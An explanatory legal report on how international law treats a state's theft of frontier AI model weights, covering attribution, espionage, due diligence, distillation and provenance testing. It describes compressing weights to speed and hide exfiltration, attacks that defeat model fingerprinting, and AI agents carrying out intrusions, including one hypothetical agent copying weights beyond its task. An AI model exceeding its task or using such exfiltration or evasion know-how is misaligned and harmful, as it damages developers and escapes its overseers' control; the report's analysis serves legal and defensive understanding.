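# How international law treats the theft of frontier AI model weights by a state

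## The facts of the case and the legal categories

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build in the United States. Once trained, it consists of a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model, which makes the file worth stealing, and many governments have intelligence services whose job includes this kind of theft. No treaty specifically covers the theft of AI models. If a foreign state steals a leading developer's weights, the developer's government has to reason from general rules about sovereignty, coercion, trade secrets, the use of force, and when a state is responsible for the acts of hackers. Most of these rules are older than the internet, and states disagree about how several of them apply to computers.

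The disagreement affects how the victim government may respond. If the copying counts as ordinary spying, which international law largely tolerates, the government may complain, expel diplomats and withdraw favours. If the copying breaches an obligation, the government may temporarily suspend some of its own obligations towards the state that copied the weights. Military force becomes a possible response only if the copying amounts to an armed attack.

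### What a copy gives and what it does not

A language model converts text into numbers, runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the figures it multiplies them by. Training sets the weights over months on thousands of specialised chips, and they are then stored like any other file. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes removing it "non-trivial but possible". Toner also said that a thief avoids the need for a world-class team, months of research, and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs.

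Theft also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. Companies normally sell access to a model without handing over the weights. Customers send questions to the company's computers, and the company can refuse to answer, keep a record or close the account. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. The holder can retrain the copy until it stops refusing requests for help with weapons or mass surveillance, a use that Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists among the motives for theft.

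An incident at Anthropic illustrates the difference between using a model and possessing it. In April 2026 the company learned that a few contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing of it, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic could end the contractors' access, but as the international lawyer Kurosaki points out in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), nobody can recall stolen weights.

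Theft may give a state a model that no customer can buy, because developers keep some models to themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and which it had no plans to release. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is worth stealing mainly if it speeds up AI research, because a country that lags behind could use it to develop its own next model. Governments can also create a motive for theft by restricting access, since a government that has just lost access to a model has a new reason to want its own copy. In June 2026, the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) take this as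 proof that a state that produces models can withdraw access within days, even from allies.

A state that hacks an AI company might also seek unpublished discoveries. On December 2, 2026 the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies jointly urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds the agency's view that adversaries already collect encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. A state with such an archive could use the findings immediately. The findings are presumably in research documents rather than in the weights, so a thief who took only the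 model would have to get it to make the discoveries again, though the thief would know there was something to find. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this would yield while the findings stay secret.

A stolen copy, however, lacks some of what the developer has. Running a frontier model for many users takes a great many chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price. Running a single copy for an intelligence service takes far less hardware, so a shortage of chips mainly limits the scale of use. The weights also reveal the model's design but little about how the developer trained it. That knowledge is in documents and researchers' heads, though Banerjee remarks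 that a thief who reached the weights has probably reached many of the documents as well. The copy also becomes outdated as the developer moves on to the next version and openly available models catch up, which is why Banerjee is unsure that another state would pay 100 million dollars or more for stolen weights.

The value of the theft depends a good deal on the thief. A country with large data centres and a laboratory slightly behind the leaders gains most. The developer still has the original, which works as well as before, but the victim state is no longer the only one to have the capability and cannot control how others use it. Kurosaki therefore overstates the loss in writing that a state whose weights are stolen "loses the capability, not merely the knowledge of it." The distinction matters because some legal tests depend on damage to a computer, and here there is none.

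As of early December 2026, no state has been publicly confirmed to have taken the weights of a frontier model. The thefts that Toner lists involved other material. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had removed large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data, which is about the size of the weights file considered here. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a developer may not notice that its weights were copied, and a government that does notice may not want to reveal how it knows.

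### Why distillation is a different act

Much of what American officials and companies now call AI theft is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones, but the disputes concern distillation by competitors. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the US government accused six Chinese firms of distillation in September 2026.

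Public discussion uses the same language for distillation and the theft of weights. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, on "theft via distillation", and describes people allegedly linked to DeepSeek as "exfiltrating" data through OpenAI's customer interface. Distillation, however, does not involve access to the weight file. Toner told the senators that it cannot steal a whole model but can speed up or replace some stages of building another one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that a distilled model usually performs much worse than the model it learned from.

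Legally, how someone copies a model matters more than how good the copy is. A distiller uses a service that the developer offers to the public, perhaps under false names and against the terms of service. The American companies themselves describe this as a breach of contract. Toner adds that it might sometimes count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, to the extent that it recreates a competitor's training data. Copying weights requires access to storage that the developer doesn't open to any customer. The argument that one state has intruded on computers in another state's territory therefore fits the copying of weights far better than it fits distillation. Proof that a company distilled a model is also not evidence that anyone took the model's weights.

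### The running case

This report tests the rules on one hypothetical case. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach, using a foreign actor's theft of model weights as one of three scenarios to examine how well the US government could respond to an AI emergency.

A developer in one country, the victim state, spent 2 billion dollars training a model with one trillion weights. Each weight is two bytes, so the file is 2 terabytes. Another country, the acting state, secretly copies the file over 20 days, at an average of a little over 9 megabits a second, roughly what two high-definition video streams use. The developer's model runs normally throughout.

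The size is, if anything, modest. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The cost is higher than Toner's range, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. Even if that cost only doubles each year, a developer that spent 500 million dollars on one model would spend 2 billion on its successor two years later.

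The thief may need far less than 20 days. Brown and colleagues concluded that an attacker could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller before sending it, with little loss in the model's performance, and that this would be enough to cut a theft from months to days. In the running case, at the same speed, a file 16 times smaller would be out in 30 hours and one 100 times smaller in under five. The thief could also send the smaller file slowly over the full 20 days, which would make the traffic much harder to notice.

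The longer a theft takes, the more likely the developer is to discover it before it is complete. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance that the developer notices. If that chance were 5 per cent, a theft lasting 20 days would finish unnoticed about 36 per cent of the time, and one lasting 30 hours about 94 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent is only for illustration, but whatever the figure, a smaller file takes less time to steal, so the victim state is more likely to learn of the theft only after it is too late to interrupt it.

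Thirty hours is a plausible figure for the running case, but five hours is speculative, because the evidence is stronger for the low end of the 16 to 100 range. In the clearest result, Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights 16 times, with a 1.6% reduction in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. The model in the running case is more than 600 times larger. The researchers found signs that bigger models shrink more easily, and suggest that 160 times may be possible for one with 70 billion weights, but they base this on how closely the shrunken weights match the originals, not on a test of what the recovered model can do. The thief must also train the copy further to restore it, at far lower cost than training from scratch.

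The rules give different answers depending on who makes the copy and where the servers stand, so the case comes in four variants.

1. The remote intrusion. Officers of the acting state's intelligence service break into the developer's servers over the internet, without leaving home. Security reviews that the press reported in December 2026 place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on the scale from Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a level too low to keep such a service out reliably.

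2. The recruited employee. The same service recruits someone who works for the developer inside the victim state and who has permission to use the servers. Anthropic takes the inside route seriously: Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes its stock-market filing on "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and reports that it has hired from the US intelligence community for roles that watch its own staff.

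3. The data centre abroad. The developer also keeps the weights on servers in a third country, the host state, and the acting state copies them there. The loss falls on the victim state, but nobody has entered its territory or its computers.

4. The private company. A company in the acting state takes the weights for its own use. Its government knows and lets it happen, without having given any order.

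### When a state is responsible

The standard test for an internationally wrongful act comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The conduct must be attributable to a state, meaning the law treats it as the state's own, and it must breach an obligation the state owes under international law.

The variants differ in which legal element is disputed. In the remote intrusion, attribution is legally simple because an intelligence service is an organ of the state, so whatever its officers do in that role is the state's conduct. Whether they carried out the intrusion is a separate question of fact. The legal dispute is over breach, specifically which obligation the state violated when its officers copied a file. In the private company variant, attribution is itself in doubt, since a state's knowledge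 of a company's conduct is ordinarily not enough to make that conduct the state's own. A lawyer might then look for a separate obligation on the government to stop harm coming from its territory.

International law alone determines whether a state's act is wrongful, so it does not help the victim state that copying the weights is a serious crime in its own courts. Linwei Ding was convicted under an American statute, the Economic Espionage Act, and his conviction established nothing about any state's obligations. The Articles also do not make damage a general requirement. Some obligations are breached only if harm follows, while others are breached by the forbidden conduct itself. When a theft leaves the original weights intact and usable, the outcome may depend on which kind of obligation applies.

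### Where the obligations come from

Obligations between states come mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from customary international law, which binds states generally. Custom is unwritten. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Neither words nor behaviour alone is enough. For example, heads of state congratulate one another on national holidays, but no one thinks they would break the law by stopping.

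Kurosaki stresses that a customary rule requires consistent practice and that the states whose interests the rule specially affects carry particular weight, so support from many governments is not enough if the main cyber powers act differently. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on the subject, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful, provided that the state could have reacted and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state that objects openly and persistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

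Spying fits this scheme badly, because states do it constantly but in secret, and seldom defend it in legal terms. The International Court of Justice said in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that a breach does not by itself weaken a rule, and that a state that excuses its conduct instead of claiming a right to it tends to confirm the rule. Kurosaki applies this to two intrusions into American government systems: the copying of more than 21 million people's background-check records from the Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, and the later SolarWinds operation. China denied involvement in the first and Russia in the second, and neither claimed that such operations were lawful. On this reading, the denials leave any existing rule against intrusion intact, but they do not show that such a rule existed.

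States have so far given almost no evidence of how they think international law applies to model weights. The Biden administration placed the first export control on the weights of advanced models, and the US government withdrew it in May 2025. Kurosaki interprets the episode as an official finding that control over weights matters to national security, but grants that domestic legislation is not itself *opinio juris*. The reasons governments give in public may come to count as *opinio juris*, so what the first victim state says will matter beyond its own case. If it responds to a theft with sanctions and indictments under its own law and never calls the copying a breach of international law, it will have created state practice with very little *opinio juris*.

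### The ladder of categories

International law sorts hostile acts into categories by gravity. Each graver category permits stronger responses in addition to those permitted for the less grave ones.

| Category | What places an act there | What it adds to the victim state's options |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly act | It breaks no obligation | Retorsion: unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats |
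| Internationally wrongful act | It is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation | A claim that the state stop and repair the harm; countermeasures |
| Use of force | It breaches the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter | No right to reply with force, on the view of the International Court of Justice |
| Armed attack | It belongs to the gravest forms of force | Necessary and proportionate force in self-defence, under Article 51 of the Charter |

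A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if it were not a response to another state's prior wrong, and it must aim to bring that state back into compliance. A government takes one at its own risk, because if the theft turns out to have broken no obligation, the countermeasure was itself a breach. Necessity is a separate plea that requires no prior wrong by the other state, but it excuses a breach only when that breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

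Suppose the victim state in the running case finds the copy in one of the acting state's government data centres and considers breaking in to delete it. Many Western governments hold that a cyber operation violates sovereignty only if it causes damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. On that view, the theft probably did not violate sovereignty, because the developer's servers kept working. Deleting the copy would stop it from running, which would probably count as a loss of function, so the victim state would need a justification that it does not have.

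## Proving who took the weights

Before the victim state accuses anyone, its legal adviser needs to know who copied the weights, whether the law treats their conduct as a state's, and how sure the government has to be of both. News reports call all of this "attribution", which obscures the fact that a government can often settle one point without settling the others. For example, investigators may identify a hacker by name without knowing who, if anyone, gave the order.

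Doubts about who copied the weights and who ordered it compound. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that a certain group copied the weights, and 70 per cent sure that, if it did, it was following orders from a particular state's intelligence service. They are then only 63 per cent sure that the group copied the weights on that service's orders.

Investigators identify the thief mostly by comparing the servers, software and working habits in the intrusion with those in earlier intrusions whose perpetrators they think they know. A competent thief sends the data through rented machines abroad, so the developer's records might show 2 terabytes going to a country that had no part in the theft. Government experts at the United Nations, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed in 2015 and again in 2021 that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory or equipment may not be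 enough to attribute it to that state.

### When a thief's conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its intelligence service, whatever the officer's rank and even if the motive is commercial. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the men had used their official status and the means that came with it. In the remote intrusion, the acting state can't escape responsibility by claiming that it told its officers to look around the developer's network but take nothing.

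Article 5 covers bodies outside the government to which the law gives some governmental authority. If a private railway company has police powers, its policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. A company that copies weights to improve its own products is also acting commercially, so Article 5 does not cover the copying, even if the state owns the company. A general duty to help the intelligence services does not change this. American officials often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which imposes such a duty on all organisations and citizens, but the law is not evidence that the state ordered a particular theft.

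Article 8 deals with private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that the victim complains of. The leading case on control is Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's argument that this made everything the rebels did American conduct. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but said that dependence on a state's money was not enough to make the rebels' abuses American acts. They would be American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened.

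The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later proposed a looser test, "overall control", in the Tadić case. Under this test, a state answers for an organised armed group if it equips or finances the group and also helps plan its operations, even if it doesn't direct each one. The International Court of Justice declined in 2007 to use this test for state responsibility. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly followed the effective control test for cyber operations, according to *Scenario 09*, a worked example on economic cyber espionage published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

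The choice of test matters most for hackers who work under contract. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by a group that the FBI calls QTFY. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. If the ministry ordered a break-in at a named laboratory, the break-in is China's act because the ministry instructed it. If the contractor chose its own targets and offered the results for sale, the client list is very weak evidence of state responsibility under the effective control test. It might be stronger evidence under the overall control test if the ministry also took part in planning.

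Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes a state's own if the state later acknowledges and adopts it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. Adoption must be clear and unequivocal, and approval alone is generally not enough. Article 11 is therefore hard to apply to a secret theft. A government that quietly runs a stolen model while denying all knowledge of it has hardly acknowledged the theft, though a lawyer could argue that its use of the model implies adoption.

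Attribution is harder when a state recruits an employee than when it intrudes remotely. The officers who recruit her are organs of the state, but she is not. If they tell her to copy the weights, Article 8 makes the copying the state's act. CCDCOE treats insiders in much the same way. An ongoing relationship of subordination may be enough, and without one, attribution depends on how much instruction and control the state actually exercised. The order of events can decide whether the copying is attributable to the state. If an employee copies the file on her own initiative and then offers it to the state, the copying is a private theft, and the state's own conduct begins only when its officers deal with her.

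The same legal test applies whether officers copy the weights from a data centre abroad or break in remotely, because the location of the servers does not change who the officers work for. But when the data centre is abroad, the evidence is in the host state, so the victim state's investigators need that government's help to obtain the operator's records. The host state may be reluctant to uncover evidence against a powerful neighbour.

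The last case is the private company whose government knew of the theft and let it happen. On these facts, none of the four articles applies, because the company is not a state organ, has no public powers, received no order and acted for itself. To attribute the theft to the company's state, the victim state would need evidence of a further link, such as that the state instructed the company or openly adopted the theft as its own.

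### Why awareness is not attribution

In September 2026, American agencies published an accusation of almost exactly this form, though it concerned distillation and not the theft of weights. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

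Under the heading "Attribution", the agencies attribute the campaigns to the companies, but do not say that the Chinese government ordered, directed or controlled them. A government's awareness of a campaign does not satisfy any of the tests in Articles 4, 5, 8 or 11. If it did, every government would be legally responsible for every crime that its police knew about and failed to stop.

The word "likely" weakens the point further. The standing rules for American intelligence analysis define it as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies used it in that sense, they see a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know. Such an assessment may be enough for a warning to industry, but it is a weak basis for a legal claim against China. A government can act against the companies themselves without any finding about the Chinese state, as the sanctions proposed in Washington would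 do.

Publishing these details also gives the accused an easy reply. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025, and R1 first appeared in January 2025, before several of the listed models existed. DeepSeek updated both models after their first release, which may explain part of the mismatch, and the mismatch does not disprove the accusation.

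### What the court decided about Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the closest a court has come to ruling on a link between stolen AI technology and a foreign state. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

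The espionage offence does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria said so before the trial, when Ding argued that no government had done either, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025). Prosecutors also did not need to show that Ding had handed anything over, and the benefit he intended for a foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical. A thief who acts alone, hoping to benefit a government that does not know of him, could therefore be guilty, but that government would not be responsible for the theft under international law.

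Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended when he stole. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), their evidence included his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also argued that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

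Ding uploaded the files to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with state bodies came from the last four months of 2023. At a June hearing, covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Judge Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer an intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding had downloaded the same files to his laptop in December 2023 as part of one continuing crime. Chhabria did not think they had presented that download to the jury as a theft.

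In his August ruling, Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He concluded that Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), so the government did not need the espionage verdict to act against his companies.

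Even if all fourteen convictions had stood, they would have established something about Ding's state of mind without showing that China did anything. Under Article 8, the inquiry starts with what officials told the thief to do. Timing is a problem in both inquiries. Contact between the recruited employee and the intelligence service in October would not show that the service had instructed her to copy a file in April. The acquittal doesn't clear any state either, since a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody had asked the jury whether China ordered the theft. But messages or payments revealed at a trial can be used as evidence both in the prosecution and in a claim against a state, and in the recruited employee's case they may be the best evidence the victim state ever gets.

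### How much proof, and whether to publish it

International law has no single standard of proof. CCDCOE calls the matter unsettled but finds that international courts tend to rely on "clear and convincing evidence", which must persuade the judge that a claim is substantially more likely to be true than not. The 63 per cent in the example above would probably not meet that standard, and courts require stronger evidence for graver accusations.

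The International Court's judgment in the Oil Platforms case (2003) shows how a strong circumstantial case can fail. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. Searchers found other mines in the same area with serial numbers that matched those on Iranian mines, including some aboard an Iranian vessel. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran laid the mine. Much technical attribution of hacking also relies on a resemblance, between the software used and software that a certain service has used before, and software is much easier to copy than a naval mine.

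Most accusations never reach a court, so the accusing government judges its own evidence. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2016 that international law requires a state to act reasonably when it gathers information and draws conclusions, but not to be absolutely certain. CCDCOE is stricter about countermeasures. It says the conditions for them must objectively exist, so an honest mistake may not excuse a state that takes them.

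States disagree about whether an accuser must show its evidence. The UN experts wrote in 2015, and repeated in 2021, that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". Western governments read this as good practice. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the Netherlands have all stated that international law imposes no general duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution. China and Russia, the states usually accused, insist that accusers produce proof.

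The Western reading is legally stronger, because "should" expresses a recommendation and states have made many public attributions without disclosing much evidence. Disclosure still matters politically, because the victim state will want other governments to join its protest, and they have to take its word for whatever it withholds. But publishing the evidence might reveal that the victim has a source inside the acting state's intelligence service, or show the thief which of the developer's alarms worked.

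Collecting evidence can also be unlawful. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still used what the sweep had found. A government that hacks a suspected state's data centre to look for stolen weights could also violate that state's sovereignty, though states disagree about whether just looking around in a foreign computer does so.

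### Recognising a stolen model

Suppose a company in the acting state launches a suspiciously good model a few months after the theft. Several techniques can test whether the model derives from the stolen weights. They differ in what access they need and in whether they can distinguish theft from distillation.

A developer can plant a fingerprint in advance by training its model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret question. If a rival's model gives the same answer, that is strong evidence of copying. But a thief can look for fingerprints or filter the answers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated all of them while keeping the model useful.

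Other tests need no preparation. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that gives the same prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more often than the unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of those the test flagged were derived from the parent, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models.

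Those figures would look worse in a search for one stolen model, because most of the models tested would be unrelated to it. Suppose a test catches 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 3 per cent of unrelated ones, and a government runs it on 200 foreign models, two of which contain the stolen weights. The government should expect to flag about six unrelated models along with one or both of those two. The result would help it decide which models to investigate further, but would be a poor basis for an accusation.

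Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtained much stronger results in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. A developer that shuffled its training data at random and recorded the order can therefore test whether a suspect model's recall of the data follows that order, which should not happen if the model is unrelated. The researchers tested more than 40 retrained versions of open models. For all but six, a match that close would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times.

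Even with odds like those, the company could argue that it distilled the model rather than taking its weights. In their advisory, the agencies already accuse Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such training would probably make the two models' answers similar, so a resemblance would not suggest that anyone stole a file. Kuditipudi and colleagues could also detect a model's training order in text it had written, so a second model trained on enough of that text might conceivably inherit a trace of that order.

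Comparing the weights themselves is a better way to tell theft from distillation. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of that starting point remain in the finished weights. A stolen model has the developer's starting point, while a distilled model normally has its own. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. One of their tests still worked after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. Compressing the stolen file and then restoring it, as in the method of Brown and colleagues, would probably not hide the match, because the thief needs the restored weights to stay close to the original.

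The researchers worked with models far smaller than the one in the running case. The largest in the training-order experiments had 12 billion weights, about one eightieth as many. Access is a bigger obstacle, because comparing weights requires a copy of the suspect's weights, and the other tests require at least the chance to query the model. An intelligence service that runs its copy in a closed building offers neither. Even a perfect match would prove only where the model came from. The company might have bought the file from a criminal, so the government would still have to show who took it.

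### Intrusions run by AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, remove some of the traces that investigators rely on. Lee describes an intrusion in Taiwan in July 2026 that the Israeli security company Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a source.

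A human team leaves hints about its identity in its working hours, preferred techniques and spelling mistakes. But AI agents work at any hour, and unrelated groups may look alike if they run the same open model with the same free software. Lee also reports that several state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after automating work with DeepSeek and other open models, which gives investigators more intrusions to sort through.

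If a thief uses an AI model to carry out the theft, the evidence left behind depends heavily on where that model runs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic could study the group's accounts and instructions because the model ran on its own service. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately creates no such record, and Lee notes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. An outside developer's logs may therefore be some of the best evidence of who gave an order, but they exist only if the thief used a model running on that developer's service.

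AI agents cause fewer problems for the legal rules than for investigators. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it counts as a tool, and what a state's officers do with a tool is the state's conduct under Article 4. If the agent goes beyond its task and copies weights that nobody asked for, the state is very probably still responsible, because it would be responsible if an officer did the same.

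Attribution is harder when the state uses a contractor. Suppose the state hires a company to map the developer's network, and the company's autonomous agent decides by itself to take the model. Under Article 8, the state's responsibility depends on whether the copying was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The agent's instructions would matter a great deal, and a vague goal such as "collect anything useful" would help the victim state's case. The effective control test is difficult to apply here. CCDCOE describes effective control as the ability to control how an operation begins, proceeds and ends, but an autonomous agent is designed to carry out the operation without anyone controlling each step. A tribunal would probably find effective control if the state could stop the agent at any time, but none has had to decide the question.

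### When attribution fails

If the victim state cannot prove who stole the weights, it may still have a claim against the state whose territory the thieves worked from. The claim rests on the Corfu Channel case. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the Court found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, because Albania kept a close watch on the strait and had lookout posts nearby. Albania had warned no one. The Court held it responsible because every state is obliged not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers call this obligation the duty of due diligence.

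In the private company variant, the government's knowledge did not help attribute the theft to the state, but it is central to this claim, and the victim must still prove it. The Court said in the same judgment that control over territory does not by itself show that a state knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. It did allow a victim that cannot investigate on foreign soil to rely more freely on inference. Knowledge would be harder to infer here, however, because a government does not see most of the data that leaves its country's networks, whereas Albania's lookouts could see the water.

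States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 the UN experts included a version of it in a list of voluntary norms. The United Kingdom takes that choice as a sign that state practice has not yet established a binding rule specific to cyberspace, and the United States and Israel have also declined to recognise one. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, treat due diligence as an existing obligation. They argue that Corfu Channel states a general rule about territory, which covers the servers located there. That seems the more natural reading of the judgment, but victim states that have publicly rejected the duty, including the United States, which has the most weights to lose, can hardly rely on it after a theft.

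Even if the duty does bind states, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, limits it to operations that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences for them. The loss of a $2 billion model with military uses might well be serious enough. The other condition is harder to meet, because the theft must affect a right of the victim state and not just the developer's property. The experts ask whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state whose territory was used had carried it out itself. If a state may lawfully copy weights as an act of espionage, it has no duty to stop a company from doing so. Distillation fails this condition more clearly because it mainly breaches a contract with the developer, so the awareness alleged in the September advisory probably gives the United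 States no claim under this rule either.

Due diligence also leaves little time to stop a theft. A government must take feasible measures once it knows of the theft, but most of the manual's experts rejected a duty to monitor networks in advance. If the company needs 20 days to copy the file, the victim state may be able to notify the acting state during the transfer, and a refusal to act would be good evidence of a breach. The victim state could also notify a third state where rented servers relay the data. If the company compresses the file and finishes in 30 hours, a government that learns of the theft a week later can no longer interrupt the transfer. Neither Corfu Channel nor the manual makes clear whether that government must then seize the copy or prevent the company from using it.

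## Whether copying the weights breaches sovereignty or is only spying

A government's duty to stop a company's theft may depend on whether the government could lawfully have copied the weights itself, so the victim state's adviser has to know when one state may lawfully spy on another's computers. The usual starting point is Rule 32 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, quoted in CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, under which peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", but the method might. No general treaty bans peacetime spying, but a spy plane that crosses a border without permission violates the other state's airspace, and a spy who reads an embassy's archives violates diplomatic law.

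Calling an operation espionage does not excuse it either. Most of the manual's experts held that an act that breaches another rule stays unlawful even when its purpose is to collect intelligence. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* reports that a minority thought espionage creates an exception for certain otherwise illegal operations. It rejects that exception because it would amount to a new excuse for wrongful acts, and nothing in international law supports one. The adviser therefore has to look at what the thief did, which was to enter a computer in another country and copy a file.

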